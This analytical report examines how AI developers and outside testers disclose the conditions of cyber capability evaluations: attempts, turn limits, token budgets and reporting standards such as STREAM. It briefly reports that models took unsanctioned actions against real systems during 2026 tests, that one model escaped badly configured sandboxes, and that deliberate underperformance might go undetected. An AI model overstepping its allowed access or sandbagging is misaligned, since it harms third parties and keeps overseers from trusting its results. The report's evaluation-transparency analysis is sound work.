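Other parts of the same report give more detail. For a set of AI research tasks, Google states that the model had 16 attempts of two hours each, drawn from 24 runs, and plots a 95% confidence interval. The cyber section doesn't give a time limit or a margin of error. Outside testers examined an earlier version of the model, but Google doesn't name them. The blogger thezvi objected that readers therefore can't judge whether the testers are trustworthy or ask them to confirm Google's account.

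### From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, like its predecessor, had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. The company's frontier safety page already listed the April 2026 version of the framework, but it named only Gemini 3 Pro under safety reports. It had no separate report giving the full conditions for 3.1 Pro.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*. It first gave access to a group of trusted cyber defenders. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google planned to give these defenders and its own teams a version without cyber guardrails.

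The cyber results that came with the announcement mostly concerned defence. Argon scored 68% on CWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix security flaws, and tied for first place. Google also tested how well Argon could find flaws in complex software written in 20 programming languages. The security company Wiz tested the model on live web systems without showing it their source code. In that test, Argon did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber at mapping the systems, finding flaws and proving they were real.

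That comparison shows which model did better in Wiz's test, but not how much either would help an attacker. The same goes for Google's example of a critical flaw in hospital software that Argon found and earlier frontier models had missed. As with Mythos Preview's discoveries, a single find doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

#### A longer report

The safety documents followed in October. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's approach to the model's safety and security on 13 October, about two weeks after the announcement. The delay mattered less than it would have for a general release, because Google had started by giving access to selected defenders.

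Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has 217 pages and the separate model card has 14, according to thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The report for Gemini 3 Pro had 25 pages. The cyber section has grown from about three pages plus part of an appendix to about seven pages. It covers threat models, the assessment against the critical level, elicitation and outside testing. Elicitation now has its own heading there, as well as a general section earlier in the report. Google also reports separately on how well its safeguards recognise cyber misuse and resist attempts to get round them, which helps readers distinguish what the model can do from what the released product will do.

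However, the assessment itself takes up only about two of those seven pages. There are about eleven pages on the corresponding assessment for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour.

Google's conclusion was also more serious than for Gemini 3 Pro, when it had ruled out that the model had reached the critical capability level (CCL) for cyber. thezvi quotes Google as saying that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" this level. "Approaching" is vague, because a model that has crossed the alert threshold is already approaching the CCL in some sense. In its November report, Google had used the clearer phrase "cannot rule out being at the CCL" for uncertain cases.

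thezvi welcomed the length of the report but found it frustrating, because he often "had no way to tell" what its scores meant. He also objected that Google sometimes compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always comes out ahead. His clearest example is a test of flattery, not a cyber test. But switching baselines would be especially confusing for cyber, where Google had already said that changes in tools and limits prevent a strict comparison between generations.

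To describe the budget of an attempt, Google may also need to add a token limit to the conditions it published for Gemini 3 Pro. A limit of 40 steps restricts how many commands a model can run, but not how long it can think before each one. Argon can write up to a million tokens in one response, up from the previous limit of 64,000, so the same 40 steps could involve more than 15 times as much text.

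#### Public benchmarks on the product page

Google also publishes cyber scores on the product page for its Gemini 4 models, where Google DeepMind compares the models with competitors on public benchmarks. The page includes Carbon, which came after Argon.

| Model | CWE-bench | ExploitGym | SEC-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 71.0% | 54.8% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.0% | 42.0% | 83.4% |
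| GPT-6 Astra | 68.0% | 42.4% | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.0% | 34.5% | No score |

Public benchmarks have an advantage over key skills because other developers can run them too. But the notes column in Google DeepMind's table is empty for all three cyber tests. On ExploitGym, Argon and Astra are 0.4 points apart, or three or four flaws out of nearly 900. OpenAI and Anthropic ran that test under different limits, and OpenAI switched to a different version of it during 2026. Without knowing which limit and version Google used, readers can't tell which of the two models is better at writing exploits.

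The same page shows how much a note can matter. Google DeepMind gives two scores for Neon, another Gemini 4 model, on the coding benchmark SWE-sweep, and labels each with its harness. Neon scored 39.0% with its developer's harness and 12.8% with a simpler one called Mini-SWE. The score of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol rose from 8.3% to 11.6% with Mini-SWE, so Neon's lead shrank from about 31 points to about one.

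## Results from outside evaluators

All three developers also have outsiders test their models, and they usually report the results in a short passage of the system card. Some of these testers publish their own accounts, which can include test conditions that the developer left out and, occasionally, a different interpretation of the same result.

### Irregular's tests of OpenAI models

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests models on its own private challenges. The challenges cover attacking networks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evading detection. The results in the table come from OpenAI's system cards for o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 and from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The percentages are average success rates.

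| | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | None given | 50 | 1,000 | None given |
| Attempts at each challenge | None given | "Multiple" | None given | None given |
| Network attacks | 29% | 49% | 88% | 100% |
| Vulnerabilities | 29% | 35% | 73% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 51% | 48% | 52% |
| Challenges solved | 23 of 36 | 25 of 36 | 19 of 22, medium and hard only | 20 of 22 |

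In the o3 card, OpenAI also splits the solved challenges by difficulty: 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It doesn't define "solved", but the numbers imply that one success in several attempts was enough. o3 solved 64% of the challenges, although its average success rate was no higher than 51% in any category, which would be impossible with a single attempt at each challenge. The 64% therefore depends on the number of attempts, which OpenAI doesn't report.

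Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would provide "only limited assistance to a moderately skilled cyberoffensive operator". OpenAI reports no such conclusion for o4-mini, which solved as many challenges as o3 in total and two more of the medium ones.

For GPT-5, OpenAI adds the limit of 50 turns. The set again has 36 challenges, but 18 are now rated easy and 14 medium, so one challenge has probably changed difficulty level. GPT-5 completed "several" challenges that o3 had failed, but its total was only two higher. If "several" means three or more and the challenges were the same, GPT-5 must have failed at least one that o3 had solved.

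OpenAI reports an outside biology test in the same card much more precisely. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran its tests ten times, and OpenAI gives the average and spread of the scores on the question sets, with a date for each GPT-5 version. It also distinguishes the normal model, which refused every prompt in SecureBio's agent tests, from the helpful-only version, which substantially outperformed experienced people. In the Pattern Labs passage, OpenAI doesn't say which version the firm tested. If it was the normal model, refusals could have lowered the cyber scores.

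#### From 50 turns to 1,000

In Irregular's tests, GPT-5 solved none of the four hard challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.4 solved all five hard challenges in March 2026. Between those tests, Irregular raised the turn limit from 50 to 1,000. For GPT-5.4, it also used compaction every 100,000 tokens.

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 had already solved four of the five hard challenges. Irregular had allowed 1,000 turns for GPT-5.2-Codex too, so models began to solve the hard challenges at about the time the limit went up. GPT-5 might also have solved some of them with 1,000 turns. Irregular could test this by rerunning GPT-5 on just the hard challenges with that limit.

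Readers can at least see the problem, because OpenAI gives both limits. It also states in the GPT-5.4 card that Irregular used the "xhigh" reasoning setting, a near-final checkpoint and only part of its suite, but it doesn't state how many attempts the model had. This is still more than OpenAI states about its own CTFs, for which it had stopped giving a round limit a year earlier.

Evasion scores stayed between 48% and 52% from o3 to Astra, while scores in the other two categories rose to 100%. Irregular and OpenAI don't explain why. The newer models may be no better at staying hidden, or some of the challenges may be faulty. The two challenges that Astra never solved must both be evasion challenges, since it averaged 100% in the other categories. The result deserves an explanation because OpenAI lists a lack of defenders among the weaknesses of its own cyber range, and evasion is the skill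 that defenders would test.

#### Averages and single successes

Irregular also tests models on CyScenarioBench, its set of long, multi-stage operations. GPT-5.4 solved 5 of 11 scenarios at least once. Its average success rate across all 11 was 11%, so it succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts on the five it solved. Astra solved 9 of 10 scenarios. Its average success rate was 59%, so it succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts on those nine.

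OpenAI reports only passes and failures for its own range, so this calculation isn't possible there. Having both measures is especially useful once a model can solve nearly every challenge at least once. On Irregular's shorter challenges, Astra solved only one more than GPT-5.4 (20 of 22, compared with 19), but its average on the vulnerability challenges was 27 points higher.

### What Irregular adds in its own posts

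Irregular gives no scores in its post on GPT-5 and refers readers to pages 31 to 34 of OpenAI's card. It does describe how the model failed, which OpenAI mostly leaves out. GPT-5 sometimes identified the right approach but didn't act on it, because it doubted the approach would work or pursued simpler ideas instead. OpenAI devotes most of the card's discussion of Irregular's work (credited to Pattern Labs) to a case study of a challenge that GPT-5 solved. Someone who read only the card would get a better impression of the model's reliability than Irregular had.

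In its similar post on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Irregular says it ran each challenge several times and used techniques designed to bring out the model's full ability. It gives no figures and refers readers to Anthropic's system card, which doesn't give the number of attempts either. Irregular had given more detail about Claude 4 a few months earlier, when it published counts and examples of failures in a separate report.

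Irregular concluded that Sonnet 4.5, like o3 and GPT-5, gives limited help to a moderately skilled operator. This wording is too broad to rank the three models, and it doesn't reflect GPT-5's much better results than o3's on network attacks. Irregular tests both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on private challenges, so it is well placed to compare them under the same conditions, but it doesn't do so in its posts on GPT-5, Sonnet 4.5 and Astra.

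#### GPT-6 Astra on real systems

The post on Astra contains many more numbers. Most of its new evidence comes from FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges in which the model attacks current software and hardware. Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular compared the two models on the same snapshot of the benchmark, which matters because updates to real products can remove flaws.

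| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty levels are unreliable, at least below Elite. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. The total scores are therefore a better guide to a model's performance than its score on the "hard" challenges, which were not necessarily harder for it.

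Irregular did not plant flaws in the FrontierCyber targets. This makes the test realistic and rules out memorised solutions to planted flaws, but it also makes failures harder to interpret. A model may fail because it lacks skill or because the target has no exploitable flaw, whereas the designer of an ordinary CTF knows that a solution exists. The highest possible score is therefore unknown, and Astra's 38% could be closer to the maximum than it looks.

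The post doesn't state a turn limit, token budget or number of attempts. Irregular writes that Astra's successful runs were "substantially less expensive" than Sol's at the same price per token, but it doesn't give the cost of either.

These omissions make Irregular's findings hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. Irregular concludes that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In OpenAI's own expert-led tests, however, Astra produced working exploits for a well-defended browser and an operating-system kernel. Irregular also reports an exploit for a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox. The two firms may have set different standards for a hardened target, or OpenAI may have given the model more time and more parallel copies. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without knowing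 Irregular's budget.

### UK AISI on Claude Mythos Preview

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic summarises cyber tests by unnamed "external partners" in about a page. UK AISI published matching results in April 2026, so it was very probably one of the partners. According to both accounts, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, but it failed on a second range, which simulates operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment). Its performance was still improving at the token limit. The table compares Anthropic's summary with UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

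| Condition | Anthropic's card | UK AISI's post |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An early snapshot | No version given |
| Size of the corporate range | Over 10 hours for an expert | 32 steps, about 20 hours for a human |
| Result on that range | Solved | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts, with an average of 22 steps |
| Comparison models | None had completed it | Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps; a chart shows others |
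| Token budget | A limit, but no figure | 100 million tokens |
| Second range | Not solved | Not solved; the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections |

The most important number Anthropic leaves out is the model's three successes in ten attempts. Anthropic writes only that the model "solved" the range, which could mean that it always succeeds or that it succeeded once. Even the institute's figure is imprecise, because with three successes in ten attempts, the standard 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 11% to 60%.

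The average of 22 steps is useful because it includes the progress made in failed attempts. The three complete attempts account for 96 of the 220 total steps, so the seven failures averaged about 18 steps each, slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

Anthropic says that the model's failure on the second range limits the size of the improvement over earlier models. But UK AISI warns that the failure doesn't necessarily show that the model is weak at attacking operational technology, because it got stuck in the IT sections. A reader of the card might conclude that the model couldn't attack industrial equipment, though the test hardly measured this.

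The institute also describes the successful attack more carefully than Anthropic does. It says that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems "where access to a network has been gained". Anthropic mentions the weak defences but not the existing network access, and it calls the attacks "end-to-end". Gaining that access can be a large part of a real attacker's work.

Anthropic also reports tests of whether the model could escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. The model found ways out of badly configured sandboxes but no new exploit against a properly configured one. The institute's post doesn't mention these tests, and the results may have come from another tester.

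#### A newer checkpoint

Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes a May post from UK AISI reporting results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It solved the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second range, which the earlier checkpoint had failed to solve, in 3 of 10. Anthropic's statement about the limits of the improvement thus described a checkpoint that the company had surpassed about five weeks after announcing the model.

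The rise from three successes to six is weaker evidence of progress than the first success on the second range. Two checkpoints with the same true success rate of 45% would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time if each made ten attempts.

UK AISI handles comparisons between models well, testing models from several developers and stating the token budgets in its chart captions. On the harder CTFs, every model had an average of five runs with up to 50 million tokens each, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the expert level. On the corporate range, some models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. The institute marks on the chart where the number of runs drops, so readers can see which results are based on less evidence.

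#### Names without results, and results without names

Readers can only look for a fuller account of a test if they know who ran it. In the o3 card, OpenAI says it gave the US and UK institutes early access for cyber tests, but the card's section on outside assessments contains no results from either. OpenAI had improved on this by April 2026, and the contents list of the GPT-5.5 card has separate cyber sections for Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI.

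Anthropic reported outside testers' findings on Mythos Preview without naming the testers. Readers could match the findings to UK AISI's post only because the institute had published so much detail. Google did not name the outside testers in its Gemini 3 Pro report either, so readers can't know whether a later publication by one of them describes the same work. Testers can report under their own names, as the US and UK institutes did in 2024 when they published their tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

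### Internet access and the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that models had reached real systems during cyber tests run by UK AISI and Irregular. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six such runs among the 141,006 the company reviewed, all involving Irregular's test environment. OpenAI (2026) reports another incident there. Readers could not have learned from the developers' earlier accounts that this was possible. OpenAI doesn't mention internet access in its passages on Irregular's tests of o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic doesn't mention it in its summary of the outside tests of Mythos Preview. UK AISI now says that open internet access and disabled safety classifiers were standard in its cyber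 tests, but it mentioned neither in its April post on Mythos Preview. The prompts in Irregular's tests told the models that they had no internet access, and Anthropic says that neither company knew this was false. A card that repeated the prompt would have been wrong, so developers need to check such conditions before they report them.

The incidents may also have affected the scores. A model with unexpected internet access could have looked up information that the test designers assumed it lacked. Anthropic doesn't say how many runs used the internet without breaking into anything, or whether any published result changed. UK AISI found a fault that could have lowered scores instead. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the model to treat the task as having no permitted solution, so a failure would be weak evidence about the model's ability. The accounts of the incidents describe some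 test conditions more precisely than the system cards did. Anthropic states, for example, that its models ran without classifiers but kept their safety training, so they were not helpful-only versions and might still have refused some tasks. Irregular told Axios at the end of July that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). According to OpenAI, Irregular is also preparing a paper on how to contain such tests.

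### What testers can see and publish

Outside testers depend on the developer for access to the model and often for information about it. When METR evaluated o3's general autonomy, it had 15 days and tested earlier checkpoints, and OpenAI shared only some of its internal results. METR found no sign in o3's outputs that the model was deliberately underperforming, but warned that such behaviour might not be visible there. Detecting it reliably would probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning. A low score on a cyber test could also reflect deliberate underperformance that a tester might miss by seeing only the commands and answers.

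Limited time can restrict an outside evaluation as much as limited access. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic says that severe time constraints limited the number of experiments in an outside test of the model's AI research ability, and it describes the results as a lower bound. For the cyber tests, Anthropic mentions a token limit but doesn't say how much time the partners had.

Developers also influence the test conditions. UK AISI can disable a company's cyber classifiers because it is a trusted testing partner. After the incidents, OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review is reasonable because the tests can harm others. But the model may score lower if the developer refuses a request, so the system card should list any refused requests.

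Some details have to be kept secret. Irregular withholds technical details of the flaws that Astra found because some may still be present in products in use. Anthropic says it can't yet release most of the transcripts from its incidents because it wants to protect the affected organisations. It promised to publish one with light redactions and was discussing a review in which METR would see them all. Neither reason justifies withholding the number of attempts or the turn limit, because publishing them would reveal nothing about a flaw or a victim.

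It is often unclear who has the final say over a system card's account of outside testing. OpenAI labels its account of METR's work on o3 as its own summary and links to METR's full report, so readers can compare the two. It doesn't label its passages about Pattern Labs and Irregular this way, or say in them whether the testers wrote or approved the text. Readers can't check the GPT-5 scores against Irregular's own post, because the post refers them back to OpenAI's card.

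## What reporting standards and laws ask for, and why developers withhold details

Developers largely decide for themselves which conditions of a cyber test to report in a system card. The most detailed outside proposal for what to include is STREAM, a reporting standard from August 2025. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* for tests of chemical and biological ability, with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies.

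STREAM has 28 criteria. For each one, a developer gets half a point for reporting a stated minimum and a full point for a more complete account. Information counts only if it is in the model report itself, so that readers can find the evidence in one place. The score measures the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test, so a developer could get full marks even if the test has no value.

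| Group of criteria | What the developer should report | Use for a cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | The ability and threat the test concerns, what a score would prove, and an example task with an answer | Carries over |
| Test construction and grading (9) | Number of tasks, answer format, scoring, origin of the answer key, and details of any human or AI graders | Carries over, except for the grader criteria where a program checks the flag |
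| Elicitation (3) | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools, harness and limits | Carries over |
| Performance (3) | Summary score, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions | Carries over |
| Baselines (5) | Human scores and how the developer obtained them, or a reason for having none and another comparison | Carries over |
| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time available to consider the results, and any disagreements | Carries over, once for the whole card |

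McCaslin and colleagues write that extending the standard to cyber would be "relatively straightforward", but no cyber version seems to have appeared. Most of the standard would need little change. Its criteria on AI graders would be useful for ExploitGym and SEC-Bench Pro, where OpenAI relies on a model to judge which flaw an exploit used.

However, STREAM's treatment of limits on time or tokens would have to change for cyber evaluations. A developer can get half a point for elicitation by outlining the prompts, sampling, tools and harness, and needs to report the limits only for the full point. That makes sense for a multiple-choice question, which a model usually answers in one go, but in a CTF the step limit can determine whether the model finds the flag. A cyber version should require the limit even for half a point. It should also add a criterion on solutions found online and flags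 obtained by an unintended route, since STREAM has none.

### How the 2025 reports did on biology

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports predate STREAM, so the developers could not have written them to fit it. For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the report separately, and then all three settled the differences. They also sent their grades to the companies for comment.

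The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for the best-documented test in the Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 for the one in the Gemini report. Each report had details that the others lacked. Google gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals. No report contained an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

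The virology test also shows that a test's format can hide a difference between models. When the models had to choose a single answer, o3 and o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio, which made the test, later had them identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated that it used the single-answer format. Reed and colleagues argue that OpenAI should also have explained how this format might affect the scores, though SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report came out.

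### Scoring one CTF test

OpenAI's CTF test for GPT-5.4 is useful for the same exercise in cyber because its description is short and OpenAI has used similar wording for years. Fourteen of the 28 criteria apply. Of the other 14, six concern human or AI graders, three concern a human baseline, which the test doesn't have, and five concern the interpretation of the card's results as a whole.

The grades below take into account the CTF passage and the general statements that introduce the capability tests. The strict column follows STREAM's rule that a developer must report every part of the minimum to get half a point. The lenient column gives half a point for reporting most of the minimum.

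| Criterion | What OpenAI reports | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability and threat | The skill and two routes to severe harm, but no type of attacker | 0 | 0.5 |
| What a score would prove | Excelling is necessary but not sufficient for High; no figure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Example task | None | 0 | 0 |
| Number of tasks | None | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format and scoring | A recovered flag, scored as pass@12 from 16 attempts; "best set" unexplained | 0.5 | 0.5 |
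| Answer key and quality checks | Public challenges with a working environment, graded for difficulty by an in-house expert; no sources named | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model version | Not stated for this test | 0 | 0 |
| Active safeguards | Not stated for this test | 0 | 0 |
| Elicitation | Operating system, tools and harness in outline; no prompts or limits | 0 | 0.5 |
| Summary score | A chart, without a reason for choosing pass@12 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
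| Uncertainty | 16 attempts, but no confidence interval in the text | 0 | 0 |
| Other test conditions | No results, and no statement that there were none | 0 | 0 |
| Reason for having no human baseline | None | 0 | 0 |
| Another comparison | Earlier models, and a warning threshold of unstated value | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total out of 14 | | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The test gets 11% of the available points under the strict reading and 25% under the lenient one. These percentages are rough because STREAM weights all criteria equally, so omitting an example task loses as many points as omitting the number of tasks. Another grader might also score a few rows differently. Even under the lenient reading, facts that a reader needs to interpret the result are missing, such as how many challenges there were and whether the model could refuse them.

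OpenAI documents two biology tests in the same card much better than the CTFs. For one, it gives the number of questions (108), explains that it replaced multiple choice with short answers to make the test harder, and reports that 19 scientists with PhDs reached a consensus score of 54%. For the other, it describes 52 laboratory protocols with three questions each and uses the 80th percentile of 12 experts, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. OpenAI therefore has no general policy against publishing task counts, human baselines or thresholds, but it publishes none of them for the CTFs.

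Much of the gap would be easy to close. OpenAI's strict total would rise from 1.5 to at least 5 if it stated the number of challenges, confirmed that it had tested the released version, said which safeguards were active and whether it tried to get round them, and added a 95% confidence interval. Stating the round limit would not raise the score, because the elicitation criterion also requires a description of the prompts. This is a flaw in the scoring for CTFs, where the round limit may matter more than the wording of the prompt.

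### Other guidance on reporting

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects published results in a common database and flags what is missing, whereas STREAM asks developers to complete a checklist. It is separate from *EvalCards* (2025), an earlier proposal. Its reporting framework draws on a review of 52 papers and covers a test from design to publication. The framework includes contamination, gaming of the test and the model's awareness of being tested, which would help fill one of STREAM's gaps for cyber. There is no pass mark, and a partly completed record is still useful.

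The database also stores the metric as part of each result, so a Cybench score at pass@30 would have a separate entry from one at pass@1, making the two harder to confuse. Among more than 100,000 results, Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. The true figure for developers may be higher if the database missed details in the text of their system cards.

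For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers can seldom compare a score with an independent one. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time. The project checks basic settings such as the prompt template, output randomness and the maximum number of tokens. These suit question-and-answer tests, but a version for hacking agents would also need to include the number of turns and the tools.

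The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also recognises the problem. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), its summary of discussions among member companies, says developers' CTF results are hard to compare because of a "lack of standardization" in elicitation, and notes that models may have seen public solutions in training. The section on capability assessments describes the kinds of test and recommends basing decisions on several of them, but does not list what a company should publish about each one.

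A common harness would make the results comparable but, as with ExploitBench, might not show each model's full ability. If every developer instead published its limits, tools and attempts, each could keep its best set-up and readers could at least see how the set-ups differ.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends disclosing as much as possible by default. It says evaluators should report a test's purpose and method, the model's settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest, and should include a confidence interval in almost all cases. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that a test can inform decisions about risk only if its design, scoring and difficulty are clear.

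### What the law requires, and who reads it

None of this guidance is binding. The European Union, California and New York impose legal requirements on developers of the most capable models, but a regulator may receive much more information than the public.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies can show that they comply by signing the act's code of practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office their safety frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. METR (2025) has published a template framework with sections on rigorous evaluations and on the contents of model reports. METR based an older version on a draft of the code.

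The code also requires a report on each model, and its requirements for reporting test conditions come close to STREAM's. The company must describe how it ran and scored the relevant evaluations, what tasks they contained and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also compare scores across model versions and test settings, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For a CTF, a sample could be the transcript of an attempt, where an official could see the prompt, the tools and the point at which the attempt ended.

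This report goes to the AI Office. The company has to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards from the summary. The AI Office may therefore know details that the public system card omits, such as the round limit for a CTF test.

California's SB 53 relies more on publication. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A summary can meet this requirement without giving the conditions of each cyber test. Developers can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

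According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised to publish the attempts and step limits of its cyber tests would therefore take a legal risk by omitting them, which it could avoid by promising nothing specific. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34%. The researchers criticise phrases such as "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment.

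New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide for companies, says that all three regimes require reports on the risks of using a model inside the company. Its example is Mythos Preview, which was available within Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public announcement. A system card comes too late to inform outsiders during that period, so regulators may be the only ones outside the company with any account of the risk.

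### Reasons for withholding details

Developers seldom explain why they omit a particular test condition. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI says it publishes only a summary of its internal report on cyber safeguards because the full report has details "not suitable for public disclosure", such as "information potentially useful to attackers". That is a good reason to withhold details of how a filter works, but OpenAI doesn't give that or any other reason in the card for omitting the number of CTF challenges or the round limit.

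A common argument for secrecy is that leaked tasks lose their value, because later models may know the answers. ISED recommends withholding a large share of any test set, because developers could also use published tasks to generate similar training material.

This argument justifies keeping private challenges secret, but a developer can still describe them. Reed and colleagues point out that a single example would show readers what kind of test it was while preserving many of the benefits of secrecy. The argument is weaker for OpenAI's CTFs, which are already public. A list of their names would help a careful developer remove the solutions from its training data, though a dishonest developer could use the list to find solutions to train on. Publishing only the number of challenges carries no such risk.

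The concern about helping attackers is harder to answer, because a developer that published its best elicitation prompts and harness code would save attackers the work of developing their own. To get full marks for elicitation under STREAM, a developer has to describe its methods in great detail, so the standard could conflict with security.

McCaslin and colleagues let a developer omit sensitive details without losing points if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. This is a sensible compromise, but readers have to trust that the body checked the details. A statement based only on the developer's documents would have repeated the mistake about internet access in Irregular's tests.

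Attempt counts and step limits are much less sensitive than prompts. An attacker who reads that a model usually succeeds within 50 attempts learns how long to persist, but could find that out with little effort by trying. Published results may also attract attackers' attention, but the score attracts more of it than the attempt and step limits do.

Harnesses can also be trade secrets. A company that has spent months improving one has a fair claim to keep the code from competitors, and McCaslin and colleagues say their standard should not force developers to reveal proprietary methods. But a general description reveals little. Google described the harness it used for Gemini 3 Pro, including how the harness handled badly formed commands. For an open-source harness, STREAM requires only the name. Competitors might infer something about costs from token budgets, but OpenAI has already published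 charts of scores against tokens for GPT-5.6.

These arguments suggest the following division between what everyone can see and what only a regulator or trusted tester should see.

| Detail | Public report | Regulator or trusted tester |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of private tasks | One example, redacted if necessary | In full |
| Prompts and harness code | General description | In full |
| Number of tasks and exclusions | In full | In full |
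| Tool list and internet access | In full, unless a tool is itself sensitive | In full |
| Attempts, step limit and token budget | In full | In full |
| Model version and whether it could refuse | In full | In full |
| Confidence interval | In full | In full |

Disclosing the less sensitive details only to a regulator can't fully replace publishing them, because independent researchers need them to find mistakes and to compare new results with their own. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, argues that a claim about a model's ability applies only to the configuration tested unless it comes with a description of the elicitation.

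The remaining argument is that developers have little time. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that companies write their reports on aggressive commercial schedules, with several teams working under pressure. This makes mistakes more likely, and the old numbers left in Anthropic's Opus 4.5 card may be an example. Tight schedules are also a reason to keep any standard short. ISED adds that too rigid a template could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

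However, the most useful details take almost no time to report. A tester chooses the number of attempts and the step limit before running the test, so both are already in the software's settings. Many of STREAM's criteria need only a few sentences, and its three-page template lists what each team should write down. A developer that runs out of time can also add details after the release. OpenAI updated another section of the GPT-5.4 card seven weeks after publishing it, and could report a round limit the same way.

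## The three developers compared

The table below shows how fully each developer states the ten conditions listed at the start for its cyber tests over three periods. "Stated" means the developer gives the condition for the tests of the models listed. "Partly stated" means it gives only part of the condition, or gives it for only some of those tests. The last column covers the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card and the Gemini 4 product page. It leaves out the 217-page safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, so gaps in the column are not evidence of gaps in that report.

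| Condition | OpenAI 2023–24 | OpenAI 2025 | OpenAI 2026 | Anthropic 2023–24 | Anthropic 2025 | Anthropic 2026 | Google 2023–24 | Google 2025 | Google 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
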